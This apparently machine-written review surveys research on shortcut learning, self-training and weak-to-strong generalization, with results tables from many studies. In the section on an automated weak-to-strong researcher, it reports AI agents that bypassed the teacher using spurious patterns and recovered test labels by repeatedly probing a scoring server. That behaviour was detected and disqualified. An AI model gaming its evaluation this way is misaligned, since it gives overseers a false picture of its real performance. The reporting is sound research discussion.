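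The networks also fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples, more than the linear cue could explain. They had apparently memorized most of the exceptions, which left almost no training error to learn from. This may be why they never learned the banded features, while the networks that received fresh data eventually learned the core feature.

A version with images gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, although one of them could reach 95.4% from the vehicles alone. Combining the answers of several networks did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which uses examples altered to cause mistakes.

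Shah and colleagues varied how simple the features were, while Hermann and colleagues mainly varied how strong they were. For each example, Hermann and colleagues generated two numbers, a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so at most 90% of the time. They multiplied each number by a chosen amplification and mixed the results into a longer input. They then measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, while linear models showed little.

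In very wide networks with one hidden layer, the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation has more influence, according to a proof that uses several approximations. By this rule, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's. Linear networks don't have this bias toward amplified features.

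Hermann and colleagues also found the effect in photographs. Using images from Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much more than it would for the best statistical classifier. Removing patches of the background, or removing its colour, raised accuracy on these birds.

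### Modelling the inputs as well as the labels

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. It can stop learning once a shortcut accounts for most of the labels. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of an input given its label, and then chooses the label that makes the input most probable, adjusting for how common each label is. The generative classifier has to predict every word of the review, so genre alone would not give it a low training error.

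Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two approaches on five benchmarks. They trained all the models from scratch with true labels and tuned them without group information. In the table, "average" is accuracy on data like the training data. "Shifted" is accuracy at a new hospital for the tissue images, in the worst region at a later time for the satellite images, and on the worst group for the rest.

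| Benchmark | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, average | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue images) | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did better on all five shifts, but not always by much. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier with rebalanced classes did almost as well, at 68.9%. On CivilComments, the gain of 8 points came with a loss of about 11 points in average accuracy.

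Li and colleagues also tested why the method works by training the same architecture in three ways on CivilComments. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict the label from the text, had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Also training it to predict the text without the label gave 35.4%, so learning more about the inputs was not enough by itself. A generative classifier, trained to predict the text from the label, reached 61.4%. The gradient from majority examples quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier, much as in the XOR model, but not in the generative one.

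The generative method's advantage depends on the data. In a simplified problem with linear classifiers, the spurious feature was right 90% of the time and the core feature varied little within each class. The generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while the ordinary method needed thousands. When Li and colleagues made the core feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse on both average and minority accuracy. It also tended to do worse than the ordinary method when the irrelevant features contained little noise, because the ordinary classifier was then less able to overfit.

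Generative classifiers favour features that consistently go with the label. This helps if the core feature is the most consistent one, but with a teacher's pseudolabels it may not be. If the labels come from a rule that checks for a word, no feature matches them more consistently than that word. Generative classifiers also need a separate calculation for every possible label to classify an input, which Li and colleagues describe as impractically compute-intensive at present, especially for image models.

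### Predicting failure from ordinary data

A developer without labels for uncovered inputs might still look for warning signs in how a network represents its training inputs. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, treat a network's vectors for one class as a cloud of points. Two of their measurements, effective dimension and utility, proved useful. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud varies, based on the points that matter most for separating the classes. Utility is low when the network has compressed the cloud too much.

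Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the training settings. All the networks had test accuracies between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its vectors to recognize classes from other datasets. Networks with low effective dimension and utility did worse on the new classes, while accuracy on the original classes predicted performance on the new ones only weakly and inconsistently.

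The next test used 20 publicly available architectures, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer set always had higher accuracy on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used for training. For 14 architectures, both measurements predicted that the same set would transfer better. Over nine new datasets, this prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

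Chou and colleagues interpret low values as reliance on a few overspecialized features, which fits accounts of shortcut learning, but they did not identify the features. Their results also come from new classes, for which the linear classifier received new labels, whereas coverage expansion keeps the same classes and supplies no new labels. The closest case they tested was corrupted images of the original classes, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

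### Whether simplicity bias is a fault

Simplicity bias can also be useful. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to encode the labels given its predictions. A cue that is 95% accurate adds about 0.29 bits per label to the second part, while a perfect rule adds none. If the XOR rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the genre rule, it gives a shorter total after about 3,500 labels. Against a 99% accurate cue, it needs about 12,400.

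They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to tell small digits from large ones and could use colour as a shortcut. Across settings, the training-set size at which networks were predicted to switch features had a correlation of 0.976 with the size at which they did switch.

In another version, the images carried watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit's shape but took many examples to learn. Networks relied on shape when they had an intermediate amount of training data and on watermarks when they had more. Here simplicity bias kept the networks from relying on the spurious feature until they had enough data to learn it.

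The same accounting may explain why a student can ignore a teacher's irregular errors. If a teacher mislabels a random 10% of reviews, no short rule identifies them, and listing them takes as many bits as it saves. A bias toward short descriptions therefore gives the student no incentive to learn them. But if the teacher mislabels every review containing "not an incredible film", one short extra rule covers all the errors, and a student with enough data will learn it.

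Two results fit this account. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, BERT's confidence helped identify random label errors but not those caused by seed words. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student models did better when true labels were used to choose when to stop training. Neither experiment varied simplicity bias itself, so its role is an inference.

The bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can widen performance gaps between groups in balanced data when one group's examples are more complex for the model. Still, coverage expansion needs some preference among rules, because a student without one could memorize the covered labels and answer arbitrarily everywhere else. The expansion works when the intended rule is simpler for the student than the alternatives.

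### What small networks leave open

A feature that is complex for a randomly initialized network may be simple for a pretrained model. The XOR proof covers a network with one hidden layer, random initial weights, one core feature and one shortcut. A language model may already represent the reviewer's opinion directly, having learned from other text how sarcasm reverses praise. Opinion would then be a linear feature like genre, and the original reason for learning genre first would no longer apply. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn in this way, but their networks started from random weights. Pretraining could also make a complex spurious feature easy to learn, so the outcome depends on how prominently the model represents each competing feature.

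Results from small networks also don't establish how scale affects the preference for simple features. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that higher-capacity models relied less on the spurious feature when task difficulty was fixed. Hermann and colleagues found that added depth increased shortcut bias, and Li and colleagues found that larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. These experiments varied different things, and none involved a large language model.

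Pretraining does not fully remove the problem, since Hermann and colleagues found that background changes also affected ImageNet-pretrained models. But patterns found in small networks do not always hold in larger ones. The geometric measurements of Chou and colleagues were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons for the two largest vision transformers, compared with 87 of 108 for the other 12 architectures.

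## When pseudolabel training removes a wrong feature and when it reinforces one

The networks in the simplicity-bias experiments learned from labels that stayed fixed. In self-training, a model labels new inputs itself and then trains on its own answers. A developer could train a student on many uncovered film reviews this way, without a teacher. If the student relies on genre, many of its answers will be wrong. Training on them often reinforces its reliance on genre, but under some conditions the student stops using genre.

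### How a model can unlearn a spurious feature

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, prove that pseudolabel training can remove a spurious feature from a linear classifier. The classifier first learns from labelled data in which the spurious feature correlates with the label. It then trains on unlabelled data in which that feature is independent of the label. For example, the new reviews of action films might be hostile as often as favourable.

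The classifier adds a score from the core features to a score from the spurious ones and predicts from the sign of the total, t. The further t is from zero, the more confident the classifier is. Training on the unlabelled data minimizes entropy, a measure of the classifier's uncertainty about its predictions. Chen and colleagues approximate entropy with the loss exp(−|t|), which falls from 1 toward 0 as t moves away from zero. After each step they rescale the weights to a fixed length so that the classifier cannot reduce its loss just by making every weight larger. They show that this procedure is equivalent to pseudolabelling if the model relabels all the inputs after every step.

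The spurious feature's weight can shrink even though no term in this loss penalizes it. Suppose a review's wording contributes a score of m towards the right answer. Genre adds s to that score for half of the reviews and subtracts s for the other half, regardless of opinion.

| Opinion score m | Genre score s | Loss when genre agrees | Loss when genre disagrees | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
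| 2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

1. When m is larger than s, opinion decides the answer in both genres. The loss curve flattens as confidence grows, so a larger s costs more on the reviews where genre disagrees than it saves on the others. Reducing s therefore lowers the average loss, as the first two rows show.
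2. When m is smaller than s, genre decides the answer. A larger s then makes the classifier more confident about both kinds of review, including the ones it gets wrong, so the average loss falls as s rises.
3. Training follows the combined effect of all the reviews. If the clearly worded ones dominate, the weight on genre shrinks. Opinion then decides more of the answers, which shrinks the weight further.

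In the proof, the spurious score follows a bell curve instead of taking two values, and the core score must exceed a threshold that depends on the curve's width. The proof's first step then uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function over a spread of values is higher than the function's value at their mean. Under the theorem's assumptions, the spurious weight falls below any chosen ε after a number of training steps proportional to log(1/ε). The number of unlabelled examples the proof requires grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many.

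### When the weight grows instead

If the starting classifier ignores opinion, m is zero for every review and training can only increase the weight on genre. Such a classifier would misclassify half of the new reviews, but Chen and colleagues show that the weight on genre can also grow when the starting classifier is accurate and has low loss.

Suppose s is 1, nearly all reviews are clear, with an opinion score of 10, and a few are undecided, with a score of zero. The classifier is so confident about the clear reviews that removing genre would hardly change their loss. Each clear review pushes s down with a strength of about 0.00005, while each undecided review pushes it up with a strength of about 0.37, so one undecided review outweighs nearly 7,000 clear ones.

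The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the core features form well-separated clusters, each smoothly spread out, so that some reviews have intermediate clarity. It also assumes that the starting classifier has a low loss on the new data and doesn't rely too heavily on the spurious feature.

The bell curve also matters because a classifier that used only a bell-shaped feature would be uncertain about the many inputs near the middle of the curve. Genre divides reviews into two distinct groups, so a classifier that goes by genre can be as confident as one that goes by opinion. If each feature takes two equally strong values, minimizing this loss leads to whichever feature had the larger weight at the start. This agrees with the earlier argument that unlabelled inputs alone cannot distinguish two possible labellings, and that the starting classifier and the assumed shape of the data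 supply the missing information.

A developer cannot tell from the entropy which outcome has occurred. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an existing entropy-based method to adapt an image classifier to blurred photographs, one at a time. Five runs that differed only in their random seed finished with entropies between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. The experiment doesn't identify which features each run used, so it shows only that similarly confident solutions can differ greatly in accuracy.

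### Coloured digits and faces

Chen and colleagues also tested multi-layer networks, which their theorem does not cover. For the digit tasks, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour correlated with the label in the labelled data but not in the unlabelled data. The face task was to identify a person's gender in CelebA photographs, with hair colour as the spurious feature. The table gives accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the unlabelled data.

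| Task | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in photographs | 81% | 88% |
| Digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits, colour tied to the digit with probability 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits, colour tied to the digit with probability 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

The labelled photographs showed 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who were not blond, so hair colour predicted gender perfectly. Self-training helped even though hair colour, the spurious feature, was still correlated with gender in the 57,000 unlabelled photographs, which had CelebA's usual mix. Hair colour had caused most of the mistakes that self-training corrected, such as classifying blond women as men. The network also kept learning from the labelled photographs during self-training, which may have helped.

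In the two-class digit task, self-training corrected the network's predictions on 349 of 10,000 test images and introduced 86 new mistakes. For 271 of the corrected images, the change matched the theory. The network's answer averaged over possible colours stayed the same but became more confident, and its answer varied less with colour.

The last row of the table shows how sensitive the method is to the starting classifier. A slightly stronger link between colour and digit turned a gain of nine points into a loss of five. Before self-training, the network in that row scored 98% on held-out data similar to the labelled data, so a developer would not have found the problem through ordinary validation.

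### Confirmation bias

A model can also reinforce its mistakes when no feature is misleadingly correlated with the label. It mislabels an input, trains on the wrong label, and becomes more confident in that label. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias and define it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudolabels.

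They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with true labels for either 500 or 4,000 images. Each network labelled the rest and updated those labels after every pass through the data. With 500 true labels, a batch of 100 images contained about one with a true label.

Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to include at least 16 truly labelled images in each batch. The other was mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, and so discourages extreme confidence. The table gives the error on validation images.

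| Training method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudolabels with neither remedy | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| More labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

During training, the network became much more certain about the images it got wrong. Both remedies reduced this effect.

The number of true labels mattered because it determined how accurate the first pseudolabels were. In a slightly different set-up, networks trained on the labelled images alone misclassified about 44% of test images with 500 labels and 19% with 4,000. Wei and colleagues' bound requires the pseudolabels to be wrong on less than a third of each class, so it does not apply to the 500-label case. The combined remedies still worked well with 500 labels, so meeting this condition is not necessary for success.

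### Classes that look alike

Confirmation bias does more damage when the mistakes follow a pattern. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that pseudolabels are concentrated in some classes even when every class has the same number of images. They examined CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class. On ImageNet, it assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times the number that belonged there.

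To find the cause, they averaged CLIP's vectors for each class and measured how close the averages were. The classes that CLIP predicted least often tended to be very similar to other classes, while the ones it predicted most often were more distinct. A different method, trained on CIFAR-10, often labelled ships as planes. In both cases, the model gave examples the wrong label where its representation placed two classes close together.

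Training on these labels made the problem worse. Wang and colleagues used CLIP as a teacher, kept only the labels it assigned with at least 95% confidence, and trained a student that also generated its own pseudolabels. CLIP's accuracy was 59.6%, and the student's was 55.7%. Raising the confidence threshold might not help, because it could make the labels even more unbalanced.

The correction keeps a running average of the probability the student gives each class. When the student generates a pseudolabel, the correction lowers the scores of classes the student has been predicting often. It also requires a larger margin between classes the student predicts often and those it predicts rarely. With the correction, the student reached 68.3%. On CIFAR-10 with four labelled images per class, the correction raised accuracy from 86.1% to 94.6%.

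This correction detects an error only if the error makes some class too common. In the film-review example, a student that classifies by genre could label half of the reviews positive, the correct proportion, and still mislabel every minority review.

*The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) measures how the benefits of self-training and related methods vary between groups. Its benefit ratio resembles PGR but is calculated for each group, and its baseline is the same model trained only on the labelled examples. A ratio of 1 means the unlabelled examples helped as much as they would have with true labels, and a negative ratio means they made the model worse for that group.

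With 25 labelled CIFAR-10 images per class, accuracy on cars started high and kept improving, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When some classes, including dogs, had only 12 labelled images, accuracy on dogs fell. Zhu and colleagues explain this with an error bound whose main term is the starting classifier's error on the group, multiplied by the unlabelled share of the data. A group with poor initial pseudolabels therefore has a weaker guarantee. The bound is only an upper limit on error, so the evidence that such groups do worse comes from the experiments.

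The differences remained when the data was balanced. In one test, the model learned to detect toxic comments from 400 labelled examples, split equally among the eight combinations of toxicity and race mentioned. The benefit ratio was 0.41 for toxic comments that mentioned white people but −0.07 for non-toxic ones. Doubling the number of labelled comments made all eight ratios positive, but they still ranged from 0.04 to 0.25.

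### Majority votes in language models

Language models now learn from their own answers in a similar way. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudolabel. Training then rewards the attempts that gave this answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can reinforce a systematic mistake. The wrong answer becomes the pseudolabel, training makes it more common, and its lead over other answers grows in the next round. The share of questions for which the most common answer was wrong rose sharply with difficulty.

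Pseudolabel training can still produce large gains. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 23.0% to 45.9% on average across three benchmarks. On one of them, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 95.0% on the easiest problems and from 22.3% to 47.0% on the hardest. The model apparently had the ability to solve many problems that it initially got wrong, and voting helped most where its answers tended to agree on the right solution.

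Liao and colleagues then gave extra votes to answers that a second model had checked by writing and running code. This raised the average only to 48.8%, but on AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The check adds evidence from outside the model's answers. This kind of check is possible for arithmetic but not for a reviewer's opinion of a film.

According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training on majority votes can help at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own pseudolabels. Some newer methods intervene when correct answers begin to disappear from the vote. This reduces confirmation bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

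### Choosing examples that contain two patterns

A developer can choose which pseudolabels to train on instead of changing them. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose a criterion based on easy patterns, which both the teacher and the student can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. An overlap example contains both kinds, and overlap density is the share of such examples in the data.

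Suppose a review contains the word "horrible" and also describes people walking out of the cinema. The teacher labels it negative because of the word. From many such reviews, the student can learn that a walkout indicates a negative review, and then label reviews that describe a walkout without using the word. It doesn't learn this from reviews that contain only "horrible", or from reviews that describe only a walkout, which the teacher labels unreliably.

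Overlap examples are not marked in real data, so Shin and colleagues estimate which ones they are. They first assume that the examples on which the teacher has low confidence contain only the hard pattern. For each remaining example, they calculate the inner product of its vector with that of every low-confidence example and take the largest absolute value. A high value suggests that the example contains the hard pattern as well as the easy one.

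Experiments on 19 language datasets tested the idea with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, varying the proportion of estimated overlap examples in the training data. The student generally improved as this proportion rose, but it could do worse than the teacher when there were too few overlap examples or too many errors in detecting them. In a simulation that hid the hard features from the teacher, most of the student's gain came on examples with only those features, which is the improvement that coverage expansion requires.

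The simulation was built so that the hard pattern determined the true label. The detection method doesn't check whether this holds in real data. If the teacher is unsure about many reviews of action films, confidently labelled action-film reviews will resemble them and so count as overlap. If most of those confidently labelled reviews are marked positive, training on them will teach the student to associate action films with praise. Shin and colleagues note that the mechanism is probably more complex than the simple version they studied.

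### A filter based on neighbouring labels

AI agents developed a variant of this method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve PGR. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents' best method reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Their version of overlap density reached 0.75.

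The agents' version differs considerably from the original. It takes a vector for each training example from the student before training, and combines four scores:

1. How well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, predicts the teacher's label from the vector.
2. What share of the nearest examples have the same teacher label.
3. How close the nearest examples are.
4. How near the teacher's confidence is to a moderate level, about 89%.

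The method keeps the half of the examples with the highest combined score, balances the classes, and trains the student on those. If the student's representation places reviews with the same opinion close together, this selection should remove many of the teacher's mistakes. A review containing "not an incredible film" would have mostly negative neighbours, so its positive label would not fit them.

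If the representation groups reviews mainly by genre, the same filter will do harm. Suppose there are 2,000 covered reviews, half of action films and half of romantic comedies, and 95% of the action-film reviews have positive labels while 95% of the romantic-comedy reviews have negative ones. An action-film review with a positive label shares that label with about 95% of its neighbours, but one with a negative label shares it with only about 5%, even if the negative label is correct.

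Of the 2,000 reviews, 1,900 fit the genre pattern, so the filter can select its 1,000 without keeping any of the 100 exceptions. Only those exceptions distinguish genre from opinion, so if the filter drops them all, nothing in the training data would lead a student that has learned genre to learn opinion instead.

The other scores don't prevent this. Genre makes the teacher's labels easy to predict from the vectors, and reviews in a large genre cluster have close neighbours. The preference for moderate confidence is meant to exclude shortcuts, but a teacher can be moderately confident about reviews that follow the genre pattern. The filter measures whether the labels are consistent with the student's learned similarity, but doesn't test whether that similarity is right.

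Wen and colleagues measured the PGR of 0.75 against held-out labels, including some from other datasets, so it is evidence that the filter suited the chat data. But a PGR based on average accuracy could be high even if the filter removed a small group of correctly labeled examples.

### Shortcuts that the agents found

The same study contains a real example of a misleading cluster. In the coding task, the student had to judge whether programs written by various language models were correct. The agents grouped the programs by likely author and found that some groups contained more correct programs than others, so authorship was a spurious feature. In the mathematics task, they found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that used this pattern to bypass the teacher.

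Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such patterns, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at each difficulty level, but they did not anticipate the ones the agents found. Their tests on unfamiliar data did not expose the problem either, because methods that exploited these patterns also did well on the harder held-out problems. The researchers therefore used only the chat task to develop methods, and Anthropic reports that it detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

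Unlike a developer without true labels, the agents could also submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so the test data in effect served as validation data with true labels. Some agents worked out individual labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose.

To test how well the methods transferred, the researchers applied two of the highest-scoring ones, which did not include the overlap filter, to the mathematics and coding tasks. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding, where the untrained student's predictions, which the method relied on, were much less accurate.

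Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates which labels are correct by combining the teacher's labels with the student's own initial preferences. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, but it improved the production model's score by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers attribute this to weak initial preferences, which gave the method little basis for correcting labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would help.

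## Minority groups in weak-to-strong training

An average PGR does not show whether a student has gained on the majority and lost on the minority. Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) studied this problem by separately varying the minority's share in the data that trained the teacher and in the data the teacher then labelled. They measured the weak-to-strong gain, the student's performance minus the teacher's. In both their theory and their experiments, this gain tends to shrink as the difference between the two shares grows. However, the theory contains an error that undermines its main example of a student doing worse than its teacher.

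### A regression model of teacher and student

The theory concerns regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. Each input has many core features, and the true answer is a weighted sum of them. Each input also has a few group features, whose average differs between the majority and the minority but which do not affect the true answer. In the example of cows and camels, the group features describe whether the background is typical. Multiplying the core features by the group features gives a representation of the background, because a typical background for a cow is a pasture and an atypical one is a desert.

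The teacher and the student each learn one weight for every entry in a fixed, pretrained representation, which contains the core features and their products with group features. The teacher uses at least as many group features as the student, so it mixes animal and background more heavily. Either model could express the true rule exactly. The teacher makes mistakes only because it learns from a limited number of noisy labels, and the student copies some of those mistakes.

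Let ℓ be the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data, u its share of the student's unlabelled data, and t its share of the test data. Teacher–student similarity, s, is the overlap between the group features that the two models use. It is zero if they share none, and it equals the number of group features the student uses if the teacher also uses all of them.

Liu and colleagues derive each model's risk, meaning its average squared error beyond the unavoidable noise, when the numbers of core features and examples grow together:

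teacher's risk = p + (t − ℓ)² × ‖μ_T‖²/σ²

student's risk = 1 + s + ‖(u − ℓ)μ_T + (t − u)Ξμ_S‖²/σ² + ε

The unit for both is the variance of the label noise multiplied by the number of core features per labelled example.

The number p is one more than the number of group features the teacher uses. Each additional group feature adds weights the teacher must estimate from the same noisy labels, which increases its error. In the student's formula, 1 + s replaces p because the student can copy only the mistakes its own representation can express. A student less similar to its teacher therefore gains more.

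The remaining terms depend on the mix of groups. The vectors μ_T and μ_S are the differences between the minority's and the majority's average group features, as represented by the teacher and the student respectively, and σ² is the variance within each group. The teacher's risk rises when the test mix differs from its training mix. In the student's risk, (u − ℓ)μ_T accounts for the difference between the student's training mix and the teacher's, and (t − u)Ξμ_S accounts for the difference between the test mix and the student's training mix. The matrix Ξ maps the student's group features to the teacher's and is zero when the two sets of features do not overlap. The last term, ε, goes to zero as the number of pseudolabels grows.

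A mismatch between u and ℓ is harmful because of how the teacher's mistakes combine. The teacher's weights on both the core features and the products are slightly wrong, but these mistakes tend to offset each other on data with the teacher's own mix of groups. A student without the teacher's group features cannot reproduce the mistakes in the products, so its weights on the core features include the average of those mistakes over its own training data. If that data has a different mix of groups, the average no longer offsets the teacher's mistakes on the core features.

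### A worked case, and an error in the formulas

Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data and 10% of the student's. The teacher uses one group feature, so p is 2, and the student's group features do not overlap with it. The squared distance between the groups is 20 times the variance within them, and the student has unlimited pseudolabels. On a balanced test, the teacher's risk is 2 + 0.1² × 20 = 2.2 and the student's is 1 + 0.3² × 20 = 2.8, so the student does worse than the teacher. If the minority made up 40% of the student's data too, the student's risk would be 1. Liu and colleagues use the same shares to argue that weak-to-strong generalization can fail. With these values of p and s, their formulas imply that it fails whenever the squared distance is more than 12.5 times the variance.

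The formulas also give the risk on each group separately.

| | Majority only | Minority only | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5.2 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Student, 10% minority data | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Student, 40% minority data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The teacher's row is impossible because a balanced test set is half from each group, which puts the teacher's risk on it midway between its risks on the two groups. Also, a student that does better than its teacher on each group cannot do worse on a mixture of them.

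The mistake is in the proof's formula for the average squared group feature. If a minority with share η lies at distance μ from the majority, this average contains a term proportional to η, but the proof makes that term proportional to η². The published formulas would be correct if the group features formed a single cloud that moved towards the minority's position as η rose. The simulations in the paper match the formulas, so the simulated data may have been generated that way.

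Correcting the term changes the outcome. If the student's group features also carry no information about the group, the teacher's risk is about 1.7 on the majority, 2.4 on the minority and 2.1 on a balanced test. The student's risk is about 1.3 on all three, or 1.0 with equal shares. For a given teacher, the added risk from a mismatch still grows with (u − ℓ)², so the theory's main qualitative prediction still holds. But under these conditions the student never does worse than its teacher on a balanced test as long as neither minority share exceeds one half, so the evidence for failure has to come from experiments.

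### Waterbirds and three similar benchmarks

One of the four benchmarks in those experiments is Waterbirds. Its training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The two minority groups therefore make up 5% of the training set.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard classifier that fitted every training image in the smallest group but still did poorly on its worst group. When they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% instead of 60.0%, although average accuracy was still 93.8%. Early stopping may therefore harm some groups in weak supervision, where developers often use it to keep a student from copying its teacher's mistakes.

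Liu and colleagues also used BFFHQ, a set of face images in which age correlates with gender: 9,552 young women and 9,552 old men, but only 48 young men and 48 old women. ImageNet-9 tests recognition of nine kinds of object, with the background taken either from another image of the same class or from a random one. Liu and colleagues built the fourth benchmark, BG-COCO, themselves by placing most cats indoors and most dogs outdoors.

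The teachers and students came from five pretrained image models: ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE. The researchers froze each model's representation and trained only a final classifier on top of it. In each of the ten possible pairs, the teacher was the model with lower accuracy on the given benchmark. All test sets were balanced.

They first trained the teachers on balanced data and raised the minority's share of the student's data from zero. They then trained the teachers on data with the benchmark's original imbalance and raised that share from the benchmark's level to one half. The table shows how many of the ten pairs changed in the direction the theory predicts.

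| Benchmark | Balanced teacher: average gain rose | Balanced teacher: worst-group gain rose | Biased teacher: average gain fell | Biased teacher: worst-group gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group. The ten pairs share five models, so they are not independent, but the pattern is fairly consistent and is stronger for the balanced teachers.

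The teacher labelled every input in these experiments, so none of them measures coverage expansion directly. The closest case is a balanced teacher whose student receives no minority images, much as if the teacher had abstained on all of them. Adding minority images with the teacher's labels helped nearly every student, which suggests that leaving them out had hurt performance. But these experiments used frozen representations and only image tasks, so a language model that adapts its representation to the pseudolabels might behave differently.

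### Why balancing the data can make a student worse

Surprisingly, when the teacher was biased, balancing the student's data usually reduced the gain, even though balancing is a standard remedy for spurious correlations. The teacher stayed the same, so a smaller gain means that the student became less accurate.

A likely reason is that balancing changes which inputs the student trains on but does not correct the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a biased teacher correctly labels 95% of majority images and 60% of minority images. If the minority makes up 5% of the unlabelled data, 6.75% of the pseudolabels are wrong. If it makes up half, 22.5% are wrong. Most of the additional mistakes match the background, such as a waterbird in a forest that the teacher labels a landbird, so a student can easily learn them.

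Balancing also helps in this example by making the background less useful for predicting the teacher's labels. The share of images whose pseudolabel matches the background falls from about 92% to about 68%. The arithmetic alone does not determine whether the student improves. In the experiments, the harm outweighed this benefit for most pairs, but not all.

Balancing pseudolabelled data therefore differs from balancing data with true labels. A minority image with its true label is evidence against using the background, but the same image mislabelled by a biased teacher is evidence for using it.

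### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose Enhanced-W2S, a remedy that does not require group labels. It starts after the student has trained on all the pseudolabels.

1. Rank the unlabelled examples by the student's confidence and keep a fraction of them, such as the most confident 40%.
2. Retrain the student on the teacher's labels for those examples, using a loss called generalized cross-entropy.

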